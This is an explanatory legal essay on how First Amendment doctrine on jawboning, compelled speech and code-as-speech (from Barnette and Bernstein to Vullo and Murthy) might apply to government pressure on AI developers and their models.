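# Jawboning, Compelled Speech and Government Pressure on AI Developers

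## First Amendment basics and the ways a government can influence a model

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech. Judges have applied it to newspapers, films, cable television and social media, and they are now working out how it applies to generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, images or code on request. Officials try to influence how these programs behave by passing laws, writing conditions into government purchasing, or simply calling the company. Informal pressure, with no law or formal order behind it, is called jawboning. Compelled speech occurs when the government requires a person or company to express something it would not otherwise say. The First Amendment limits both, but whether anyone can enforce the limit depends a good deal on the method the government used and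 the part of the AI system it targeted.

### Whom the amendment binds and what it covers

The Congressional Research Service (2022), Congress's in-house research body, explains that the First Amendment restrains federal and state governments but generally not private parties. A user whose request is refused by a chatbot therefore has no First Amendment claim against the company that made it. The exceptions are narrow. One covers private bodies that exercise a power traditionally belonging only to the state, but running a forum for other people's speech is not such a power.

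The First Amendment restricts the government, and the exceptions that extend it to private companies are narrow. According to Justia's summary of *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had put a private nonprofit, MNN, in charge of the public channels on Manhattan's cable system. MNN aired a film that criticised MNN, and later suspended the filmmakers from its services. They sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which started from the principle that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A licence, a government contract or heavy regulation does not by itself make a company part of the state, so an AI developer can sell to the Pentagon and still hold free-speech rights against it.

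Courts can uphold a rule about an activity even when the First Amendment covers that activity, meaning that the Amendment applies to it. Whether the particular rule is valid is a separate question, called protection. For example, adults have a constitutional right to see at least some of what pornographic websites publish, yet Texas may require those websites to check their visitors' ages.

Whether the First Amendment covers AI output at all is disputed, partly because the program itself is not thought to have rights, so any rights must belong to someone else. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) consider three candidates: the company that built the model, the user who reads its answers, and the user who creates their own speech with it, much as one uses a camera. They find the company's claim the hardest to support, since its staff have neither written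 nor seen most of what the model produces. They rely most on the reader's rights, because American courts have protected advertising and even foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the people who receive it, and a reader can gain as much from a chatbot. Others, including the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, doubt that speech deserves this protection when no human in any real sense programmed it.

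### How hard a court looks

Once a court decides that the First Amendment applies, it chooses which test to use, and that choice often decides the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is a recent guide to how courts choose. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, and the law defined that term to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who provides only talk therapy, sued.

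A content-based rule regulates speech because of its subject or message. It triggers strict scrutiny, which rules rarely survive because the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A viewpoint-based rule goes further and favours one opinion on a subject over another. Colorado's law let Chiles support a client through a gender transition but barred her from helping a client who wanted to move the other way, so the Court held that the law discriminated by viewpoint. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law restricting AI output that discusses abortion or climate change, or that criticises the government. The topic limits would be content-based, while the limit on criticism would be viewpoint-based because praise would stay legal.

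Courts apply a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules that apply regardless of what the speech says. They uphold such a rule if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on chatbots sending unprompted messages overnight, whatever the messages contained, would probably get intermediate scrutiny. Rational-basis review is even easier to satisfy, since a law survives if some conceivable facts could justify it. Courts use it for laws that restrict only speech in a few long-established unprotected categories, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity.

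The test a court chooses can decide whether a law survives. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the case about the Texas age checks, three courts applied different tests to the same statute. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because it found that the age check burdened adults only incidentally, and upheld the law by six votes to three. Under that test, the law could stand even though a less restrictive method, such as filtering software, was available.

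Much of the argument is therefore about which test applies, and governments have an incentive to describe a speech rule as something milder. Colorado called Chiles's talk a "treatment", but the Court held that the label doesn't matter if the law regulates speech in the case at hand. A legislature that calls a chatbot's answers a "product" should expect courts to ask the same question. Two kinds of law can receive lighter review. The first requires businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech, and the second regulates conduct and only incidentally affects speech. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says the Court has treated the second kind inconsistently, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis.

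The Texas plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications. A successful facial challenge invalidates the law for everyone, but the challenger has far more to prove than in an as-applied challenge, which is what Chiles brought. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks and objected only to the law's application to her conversations. A win in an as-applied challenge may leave the law in force against everyone else.

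Both cases also reached the Supreme Court on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. The judge predicts whether the challenger will win, and also weighs the harm of waiting, the hardship on each side and the public interest. The decision on the injunction therefore doesn't settle who wins the case. In *Chiles*, the justices ruled 8–1 that the lower courts had applied too weak a test when they refused an injunction, and sent the case back. They did not strike the law down, although SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, reported a strong hint that it would fail.

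### The flag salute and the licence plate

Most free-speech law is about silencing people, but the law on making them speak starts with a dispute over the flag salute in West Virginia schools. In January 1942 the state's Board of Education ordered every public-school pupil to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Children who refused faced expulsion. The law then treated them as unlawfully absent, and their parents could be fined up to $50 and jailed for up to thirty days. Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the flag as a graven image of the kind Exodus forbids, refused. They offered a substitute pledge of respect for the flag, but the Board made no concession.

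In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory flag salute, three years after upholding one. It held that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force people to profess it. The objector's reasons do not have to be religious. Officials may still promote national unity "by persuasion and example", and a state may require schools to teach history and civics, but it may not make a pupil declare a belief. The Court also suggested that the government needs a more urgent justification for forcing someone to affirm an idea than for forcing them to keep quiet.

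*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the principle from what people say to what they display on their property. New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on the license plates of private cars and made it a crime to cover the words. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, covered them, saying that life was more precious than freedom. The state prosecuted him three times in five weeks, and he served 15 days in jail after refusing to pay his fines. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment includes a right not to speak, and that New Hampshire could not turn the Maynards' car into a "mobile billboard" for its message, even though most people liked the motto.

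The Court then weighed the state's reasons. New Hampshire said the motto helped police identify passenger cars, but the plates already carried a distinctive pattern of letters and numbers. The state also wanted to encourage pride and individualism. The Court answered that the state could do that by other means, but that an interest in spreading an ideology cannot outweigh a person's right not to be its courier.

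Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Wooley*, thought that nobody had made the Maynards say anything. He compared state license plates to the coins marked "In God We Trust" that atheists carry, and thought no one would take either as a statement of belief. The majority replied that people readily associate a car with its driver, whereas money passes from hand to hand and is usually carried in a purse. This disagreement will matter for AI if a state dictates a sentence that every chatbot must produce. A developer can cite *Wooley* to argue that the state has commandeered its property, and the state can answer, as Rehnquist did, that no user would mistake the sentence for the company's opinion. *Wooley* helps the developer most when the sentence is ideological, and less when it is a dry factual notice.

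### Where a model's behaviour gets set

A developer can shape what its model does at several stages. The first is choosing the training data, the text and images from which the model learns statistical patterns. As an example, Paradis (2024) notes in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC.

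The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further so that it tends towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Human reviewers may rate its answers, or the developer may write a document describing how the model should behave and train the model to follow it. Volokh and colleagues cite an early example from 2022, in which researchers gave a model a written "constitution" on how to respond to queries.

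After training, the developer can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message and that users normally do not see. Software can also rewrite the user's request. Paradis writes that Google appears to have done this with Gemini, adding diversity terms to people's prompts behind the scenes, and that the results drew ridicule. An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answer and can block or replace it. The developer can also set a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not use the model for. The developer enforces this policy by threatening to close accounts, not by changing the model.

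Changing the training data can take months and require a new model. A developer can edit a system prompt in an afternoon, and outsiders may never find out. A quiet request is therefore most likely to work at the late stages, while a government that wants to influence the early ones will usually need a formal written requirement.

| What the government does | Form | Where it most easily takes hold | Who is best placed to sue |
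|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Informal | System prompt, output filter | Usually nobody, since persuasion is lawful |
| Threat | Informal | Usage policy, system prompt | The developer, if it can prove the threat |
| Contract term | Formal | Fine-tuning and its written specification, usage policy | A developer that wants or loses the contract |
| Disclosure duty | Formal | Training data | The developer that must publish |
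| Output rule | Formal | Output filter, fine-tuning | The developer, perhaps also users as readers |
| Licence | Formal | The whole model, before release | A developer that needs the permission |

A government threat can target any stage of a model's development, and a disclosure requirement can cover a developer's safety tests as well as its data. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked, used computing power to determine which models developers had to report on. China has an especially blunt rule on outputs, which requires AI systems to "adhere to the socialist core values". A similar American rule would be viewpoint discrimination, and it is hard to imagine a court upholding it. Contract terms are harder to judge because the government, like any buyer, may choose what it buys. They become suspect when the government will do business only with companies that give up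 a constitutional right, which lawyers call an unconstitutional condition.

The level of scrutiny may also depend on the stage. Paradis argues that the algorithms that run a model are mostly instructions for doing something, so the government can regulate their distribution under intermediate scrutiny. He considers the trained model an edited compilation of speech and argues that rules aimed at it should face strict scrutiny. The legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein disagree about the trained model. They argue that its weights, the numbers that training produces, almost never express anyone's ideas because no human writes them or can read them.

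The formality of government action matters most when a plaintiff tries to establish standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A statute makes this fairly easy to show, even before anyone enforces it. Chiles had standing because she had counselled clients in ways the text of the new law forbade, wanted to continue, and faced a state that would not rule out enforcing the law against her.

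Informal pressure leaves no statute or written order to challenge. Under *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* and *NRA v. Vullo*, the plaintiff must first show that an official made a threat and did not merely try to persuade. A user must also show that the government caused the loss, which the social-media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed to do. If the company would have changed its model anyway, the user is challenging a private decision, which the First Amendment does not restrict. The developer knows what the official said, but that official may also be its regulator or customer. The developer may therefore prefer to edit the system prompt and say nothing, in which case users who stop getting an answer will not know that an official was involved.

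## The computer code cases: when is software speech?

The First Amendment limits what a government may do to software only if the software counts as speech. American courts first dealt with this question in the 1990s, when federal rules treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can open them. Exporting strong encryption required a licence, and posting it on the internet counted as exporting it. AI developers defending their code or models in court will mostly cite the cases that followed.

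### Encryption and export licences

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in a computer program, and wanted to share both with other cryptographers. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a trial judge agreed with him. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also agreed with him, by two votes to one.

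The panel's reasoning depended on the kind of code. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, such as Python, and other software translates it into object code, the instructions that the machine runs. The panel held that Bernstein's source code was expressive because cryptographers used such code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. Judge Krause, who reviewed the early code cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), notes that the panel had evidence of these uses. It had no such evidence for object code and expressed no opinion on it.

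The panel struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. According to LexPlug's case brief, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the panel held that officials had boundless discretion and did not have to decide promptly or face review by a judge.

The ruling lasted less than five months. The Department of Justice announced in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) that it would ask the court to rehear the case. That September, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) granted a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never happened. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules for open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit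 sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too but never won another appeals ruling. Lawyers still quote the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, though it isn't binding on any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but told him he would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed the trial court's ruling against him and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

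The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score. Most people cannot read a score, but musicians use scores to communicate, much as programmers use source code. Unlike the *Bernstein* panel, the court did not ask how anyone used the particular programs. What the code did on a computer would matter later, when the trial judge weighed the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the export rules, old or amended, were valid. *Junger* is still the law in that circuit.

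### What a program communicates and what it does

In late 1999 Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption film studios put on DVDs, on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools for getting around copy protection. Corley argued that the code was speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, in New York, agreed but still ruled against him.

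The Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected, but that what a program conveys to an ordinary user sometimes is. Corley's strongest claim was that programmers could learn from DeCSS by reading it, and the court accepted this for both source code and object code because some people can read either. But DeCSS also decrypted DVDs, and the Act applied to it only for that reason, so it would have been just as illegal if it had taught nobody anything.

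To decide how closely to examine such a law, courts use a test that comes from a draft-card burning. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying the cards. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. When one act combines speech with something else, the Court held, the government may restrict it on four conditions:

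- The government has the constitutional power to regulate the matter.
- The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
- The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

Later decisions relaxed the last condition, producing the intermediate scrutiny that the Texas age checks survived. The condition about suppressing expression often matters most. Congress could ban burning draft cards because it wanted men to keep them, but it could not have banned burning them *in protest*, because that rule would have targeted the message.

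DeCSS fits this pattern. The government wanted to prevent unauthorised copying, which has nothing to do with what a programmer might learn from the code. Corley also suggested no way to keep a working decryption tool off the internet while restricting less speech. The Second Circuit therefore upheld the law, and in 2002 Corley decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

The same court had been less protective of software a year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and they advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The regulator said the defendants had to register as trading advisers. The defendants argued that this would violate their free-speech rights because the program merely gave customers information. The court disagreed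 because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. It made no difference that a person, rather than a machine, placed the trade. A newsletter that offered the same tips for readers to consider would have had a far stronger free-speech claim.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

*Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* all involved people who wanted to publish code. In February 2016, Apple used these cases to argue that the government could not force it to write code.

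A federal magistrate judge in California had ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the operating system without that feature or the delays between guesses. Apple would also have to sign the software with its cryptographic key, because an iPhone runs only operating systems that Apple has signed.

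Apple's main argument was that the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute, did not authorise the order. It also argued that the order compelled speech, because code is speech and the government wanted Apple's engineers to spend weeks writing code that contradicted the company's views on security and privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that Apple vouches for software by signing it, so an order to sign the code would force Apple to vouch for it. Prosecutors answered that nobody outside Apple would see the code and that the government cared only about what the code did.

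No court settled the matter. The day before the March hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data, and the judge cancelled the order. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar request in a drug case, ruling only that the All Writs Act did not allow it.

Apple's argument was weaker than its list of precedents suggests. Under *Corley*, the First Amendment covers code that one programmer shows another, but Apple's new code would have gone from Apple to a phone. Apple's point about the signature is better, since a signature conveys something to people, though it is mainly for the phone to check. The dispute could easily return in an AI case, for instance if the government ordered a developer to retrain a model. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production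 Act against Anthropic, which a later section covers, came close to that.

### Files for printable guns

The most recent rulings are about guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action, and the company took the files down. That November the state made it a crime to give, to residents without a manufacturer's licence, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or its parts. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them unanimously.

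Defense Distributed argued that all code is speech. Krause, writing for the court, held that only some code is, and that the person claiming protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. A law-journal post, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), calls this a new five-factor test.

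Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. She reasoned that playing or composing from a score is always expressive, while code can perform a task without expressing anything. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't give anyone a right to do it. She preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

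None of this settled whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed many types of file, including plain-text notes about federal gun laws that New Jersey's statute does not restrict. It did not explain which files could program a printer or what ideas those files conveyed. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add these facts, but they declined.

Both sides have described the result in their own favor. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* comes from a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, and its title overstates the ruling. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the result to legal technicalities, which leaves out the new rule about who must prove what.

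That rule is the main thing at stake in the rest of the case. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April, The Jersey Vindicator reported, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, that other appeals courts wait until a later stage of the analysis to consider what code does. The timing matters because a state that restricts source code must always justify itself under *Junger*, whereas under the Third Circuit's approach it may not have to justify anything until the publisher has shown that the code expresses something.

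*Rigby v. Jennings* (2022) concerned a Delaware law that bans people from possessing untraceable guns, making them at home, or sending gun-printing files to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. In an odd result, Judge Noreika temporarily blocked the bans on possession and home manufacture but left the file ban in force, noting that hobbyists could still exchange information about how to print a gun. Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site, asked in *Federal judge halts enforcement of parts of Delaware "ghost gun" ban* (2022) how a state could suppress instructions for making something that is legal to make.

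On 10 September 2026 Noreika gave final rulings along the same lines. The bans on possession and home manufacture violate the Second Amendment, and the ban on sharing files stays. The plaintiffs may therefore build an unserialised gun at home, but sending them the file for printing one is a crime. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Judge Nixes Delaware's Ban on Possessing 'Ghost Guns' and Home Manufacturing*, says the judge was arguably bound by a Third Circuit ruling that code is not expressive speech. That misstates the ruling, which said that the First Amendment covers some code and that Defense Distributed had not shown it covered the company's own. The case continues. The Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the plaintiffs, lists an October request by Delaware to change the judgment and the coalition's opposition of 12 November.

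### Training code

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit's decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but only if judges find the code expressive. For an AI developer, that finding would probably differ between a model's training code, its weights, and its output.

Training code has the best claim to protection under these cases. Engineers write it in ordinary programming languages, and researchers publish it so that others can check and reuse their methods, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, even though it argues that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The claim is weaker for code that never leaves a company's servers, because that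 code mostly instructs machines. A court would probably see a cap on the computing power used for training as a rule about conduct, because the cap would limit how developers run a training program but leave everyone free to publish and discuss it.

### Model weights

It is harder to decide whether model weights are speech. Weights are a very large file of numbers, which a developer can post online for anyone to download, as it might a book. People who regard weights as speech can point out that *Junger* protected source code, which most people cannot understand, and that *Corley* extended coverage to object code, which even fewer can read. Researchers also analyze published weights to learn how models work, so a release can serve as evidence for a scientific claim, much as source code did for cryptographers.

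Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue, by contrast, that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Object code translates instructions that a programmer chose, whereas an automated process adjusts weights until the model performs well. Most people download weights to run them, which makes weights look more like the pilot's chart than a book about flying.

Mark and Scher think model weights are probably unprotected. They begin with *Bernstein*, which they read as holding that object code is not speech. The panel left that question open, so *Bernstein* gives them less support than they suggest.

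Publishers of weights might also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and spreading information is speech. The Third Circuit discounted that remark, noting that the Supreme Court had assumed the data in *Sorrell*, records of what doctors prescribed, were a mere commodity. Yet the Supreme Court struck down the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. So *Sorrell* may help an AI developer even if weights are not speech, provided the government restricts them because of the views expressed in a model's output.

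A court that follows the Third Circuit will probably decide case by case whether weights are speech. A researcher who releases a small model alongside a paper about its inner workings could show an expressive use. A company that ships a large model to paying customers would find that harder. Even the researcher could lose if a state bans the model's release because it can help someone build a biological weapon. That ban targets what the weights do, and *Corley* points to intermediate scrutiny. A court should apply strict scrutiny if the state instead bans a model for criticising the governor, because the restriction is then about the message. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing weights would also raise the prior-restraint problem from *Bernstein*, which the section on enforceable alignment requirements discusses.

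### Outputs

The code cases offer less guidance on a chatbot's answers, which usually reach a person in plain English. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, covered in its own section, concerns whether those answers are speech. But *Vartuli* and *Corley* do suggest where protection might stop. A user who asks a model about interest rates can read the reply, doubt it and ignore it. If an AI agent instead sends a buy order straight to a broker's computer, no human judges the message, and under *Corley* an instruction to a machine is not speech.

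Some outputs fall in between, such as a dosage that a nurse enters exactly as the model gives it. The *Vartuli* court considered how the sellers had advertised their program, so a company that tells customers to trust its model without checking may weaken its own free-speech defence. How an output is used can also affect whether it counts as speech. A student who asks a model for an encryption program to study is in roughly the position of Bernstein's readers, but the same program has no reader if an agent writes and runs it without showing anyone.

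## Bantam Books, Vullo and Murthy v. Missouri: when pressure becomes coercion

New Jersey put its ban on gun files in a statute, so Defense Distributed knew which rule to challenge. Jawboning involves no formal rule to challenge, but since 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court has treated an official's informal message as censorship if it amounts to a threat. Two 2024 decisions, *NRA v. Vullo* and *Murthy v. Missouri*, deal with how to recognise a threat and who can sue over one.

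### The Rhode Island book lists

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*, its first five members were a priest, a minister, a rabbi, a retired librarian and a hardware store owner, who was the chairman. They read books and magazines and voted on which were "objectionable" for people under 18. They had no power to ban books or prosecute booksellers.

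The commission could send notices, and Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor, received at least 35. In the first, the commission told Silverstein that police chiefs had the list and that the attorney general would act if he did not comply. In later ones, it thanked him for his cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what he had done. Silverstein collected the unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers, and he testified that he did this to avoid a court case. One of the listed books was the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene, which meant that the First Amendment protected them.

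Four publishers sued. Rhode Island answered that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore, and the state's highest court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but the trial judge had found that his compliance was not voluntary. The Court thought this unsurprising, because people take a public officer's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution seriously.

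The commission's lack of formal power counted against it. To convict a bookseller, the state would have had to prove at trial that the book was obscene. The commission got the same book off the shelves, for adults as well as minors, without a hearing or a judge's review, and under a standard so vague that Silverstein had to guess what was wrong with each title. The Court called this a prior restraint, the same objection the *Bernstein* panel later made to export licences for encryption.

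The Court said that police can still consult a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help him obey a valid law. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, would have allowed more. He thought "a word to the wise" would cure the commission's overbearing tone, and that a distributor who disagreed could ask a court for a ruling or wait for a prosecution.

The Court explained in a footnote that a distributor who loses a few titles is unlikely to go to court because he has too little at stake, whereas a publisher loses its investment in the book. The Court therefore let the publishers sue, although the commission had never written to them.

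### The NRA's insurers

Maria Vullo had the formal power that the Rhode Island commission lacked. As head of New York's Department of Financial Services, she could investigate any insurer or bank in the state, bring civil charges and refer cases for prosecution. In 2017, after a tip from a gun-control group, she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. The policy broke New York law by covering intentional crimes, and the NRA had promoted it without a licence. She then widened the investigation to the NRA's other insurance.

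The NRA alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London on 27 February 2018 and offered to have her department overlook insurance-law violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's scaled back its business with the NRA and stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent guidance letters encouraging the companies she regulated to review their ties to "gun promotion organizations" and manage the "reputational risks". She and Governor Cuomo also issued a press release urging the companies to join the firms that had already cut ties. Lloyd's and two other companies later admitted breaking insurance law, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

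In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the NRA's allegations, if true, showed a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It did not matter that the insurance was illegal, or that Vullo had targeted the NRA's business relationships rather than its speech. The Court also said that her offer to Lloyd's was coercive whether one called it a threat or an inducement, so an official can't escape the rule by promising leniency instead of threatening punishment.

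Vullo remained free to criticise the NRA. Under the government speech doctrine, the Free Speech Clause doesn't apply when officials state the government's own views, and they need not present opposing views. Without the doctrine, a health department could hardly campaign against smoking. But it does not allow an official to use the powers of her office to enforce her opinion.

The Court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true because Vullo had asked for dismissal before any evidence was heard. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) predicted that the case would go to trial. But the Second Circuit had also held that Vullo had qualified immunity, and the Supreme Court had not agreed to review that question. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The encyclopedia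 entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* cites reports that the Second Circuit dismissed the suit in 2025.

### Telling a request from a threat

In *Bantam Books* the Court had looked at the commission's authority, what it wrote and how the distributor reacted. Appeals courts now usually ask about four things:

- the wording and tone of the message
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
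- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the message mentions bad consequences for refusing

Volokh (2024), who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, collects the main appeals cases in *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms*. In 1980 the head of New York City's Human Resources Administration wrote to department stores asking them not to sell a board game that mocked people on welfare. He said that their cooperation would be "a genuine public service". The Second Circuit found the letter lawful. The official had no power over the stores, and Volokh wonders how the case would have gone if the letter had come from the sheriff.

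Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on Backpage, a site that carried sex ads. He signed as sheriff and asked for the name of a contact within a week. A member of his staff had suggested reminding the companies that they might face prosecution for money laundering. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit held that the letter was probably coercive, though it contained no explicit threat.

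An official who lacks direct regulatory power can still make a threat. The borough president of Staten Island had no control over billboards when he asked a company to take down a billboard with a message against homosexuality. But he mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company got from its billboards in the borough, and told it to call his lawyer. The Second Circuit held that a jury could find that he had implied a threat.

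The recipient's reaction also matters. A village trustee in New York wrote to the local Chamber of Commerce about an ad, published in its newspaper, that criticised officials. He mentioned that he had made a list of the local shops he used. The Chamber stopped publishing the paper. The Second Circuit thought that the Chamber's giving in so quickly was evidence of a threat, even though no police officer had contacted it.

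These factors don't always give a clear answer. In 1986 the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography wrote to companies such as the owner of 7-Eleven, enclosing testimony that they sold pornography and saying it would treat silence as agreement. The D.C. Circuit found no threat, because the commission had no link to prosecutors and had not mentioned prosecution. But a shop owner might have thought the commission's name made such a link obvious.

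Volokh suggests borrowing from labour law. Employers may argue against a union, but courts interpret what they say in light of the workers' dependence on them for a living, because dependent listeners pick up hints that others would miss. A company hears its regulator in much the same way. Officials could still make requests under this approach, but they would have to be clearer that refusing would have no bad consequences.

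### What officials told the platforms

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) involved far more officials, companies and messages than *Vullo*. Its record covers contacts between federal officials and social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic and around the 2020 and 2022 elections.

White House staff were the most aggressive. In 2021 they questioned Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, about vaccine misinformation and pushed to have particular content removed. When Facebook left one post up, an official complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was considering its options. White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

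Other contacts look more like ordinary advice. The Surgeon General published a health advisory asking platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged examples of false posts, but Facebook had approached the CDC first, and platforms often asked it to check facts. The FBI warned about Russian hacking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election claims, usually adding that it would not reward or punish a company for its decision. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Volokh (2025) gives that disclaimer little weight because CISA didn't regulate the platforms, so the threat to them was action by other, more powerful parts of the government.

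Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social media users later joined them as plaintiffs. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, granted a broad preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit narrowed it but agreed that some officials had probably broken the law. The court considered encouragement as well as coercion, relying on a 1982 Supreme Court case about nursing homes. Under that case, the government is responsible for a private decision if it encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice is legally the government's. The Fifth Circuit applied this test to the CDC, which it found had coerced nobody but had become deeply involved in the platforms' moderation. Under the narrowed injunction, officials could not coerce or "significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech.

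### Why the Supreme Court decided only standing

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that no plaintiff had standing to seek the injunction. Because the plaintiffs wanted to restrain officials but complained of injuries caused by platforms, they had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff because of at least one defendant official.

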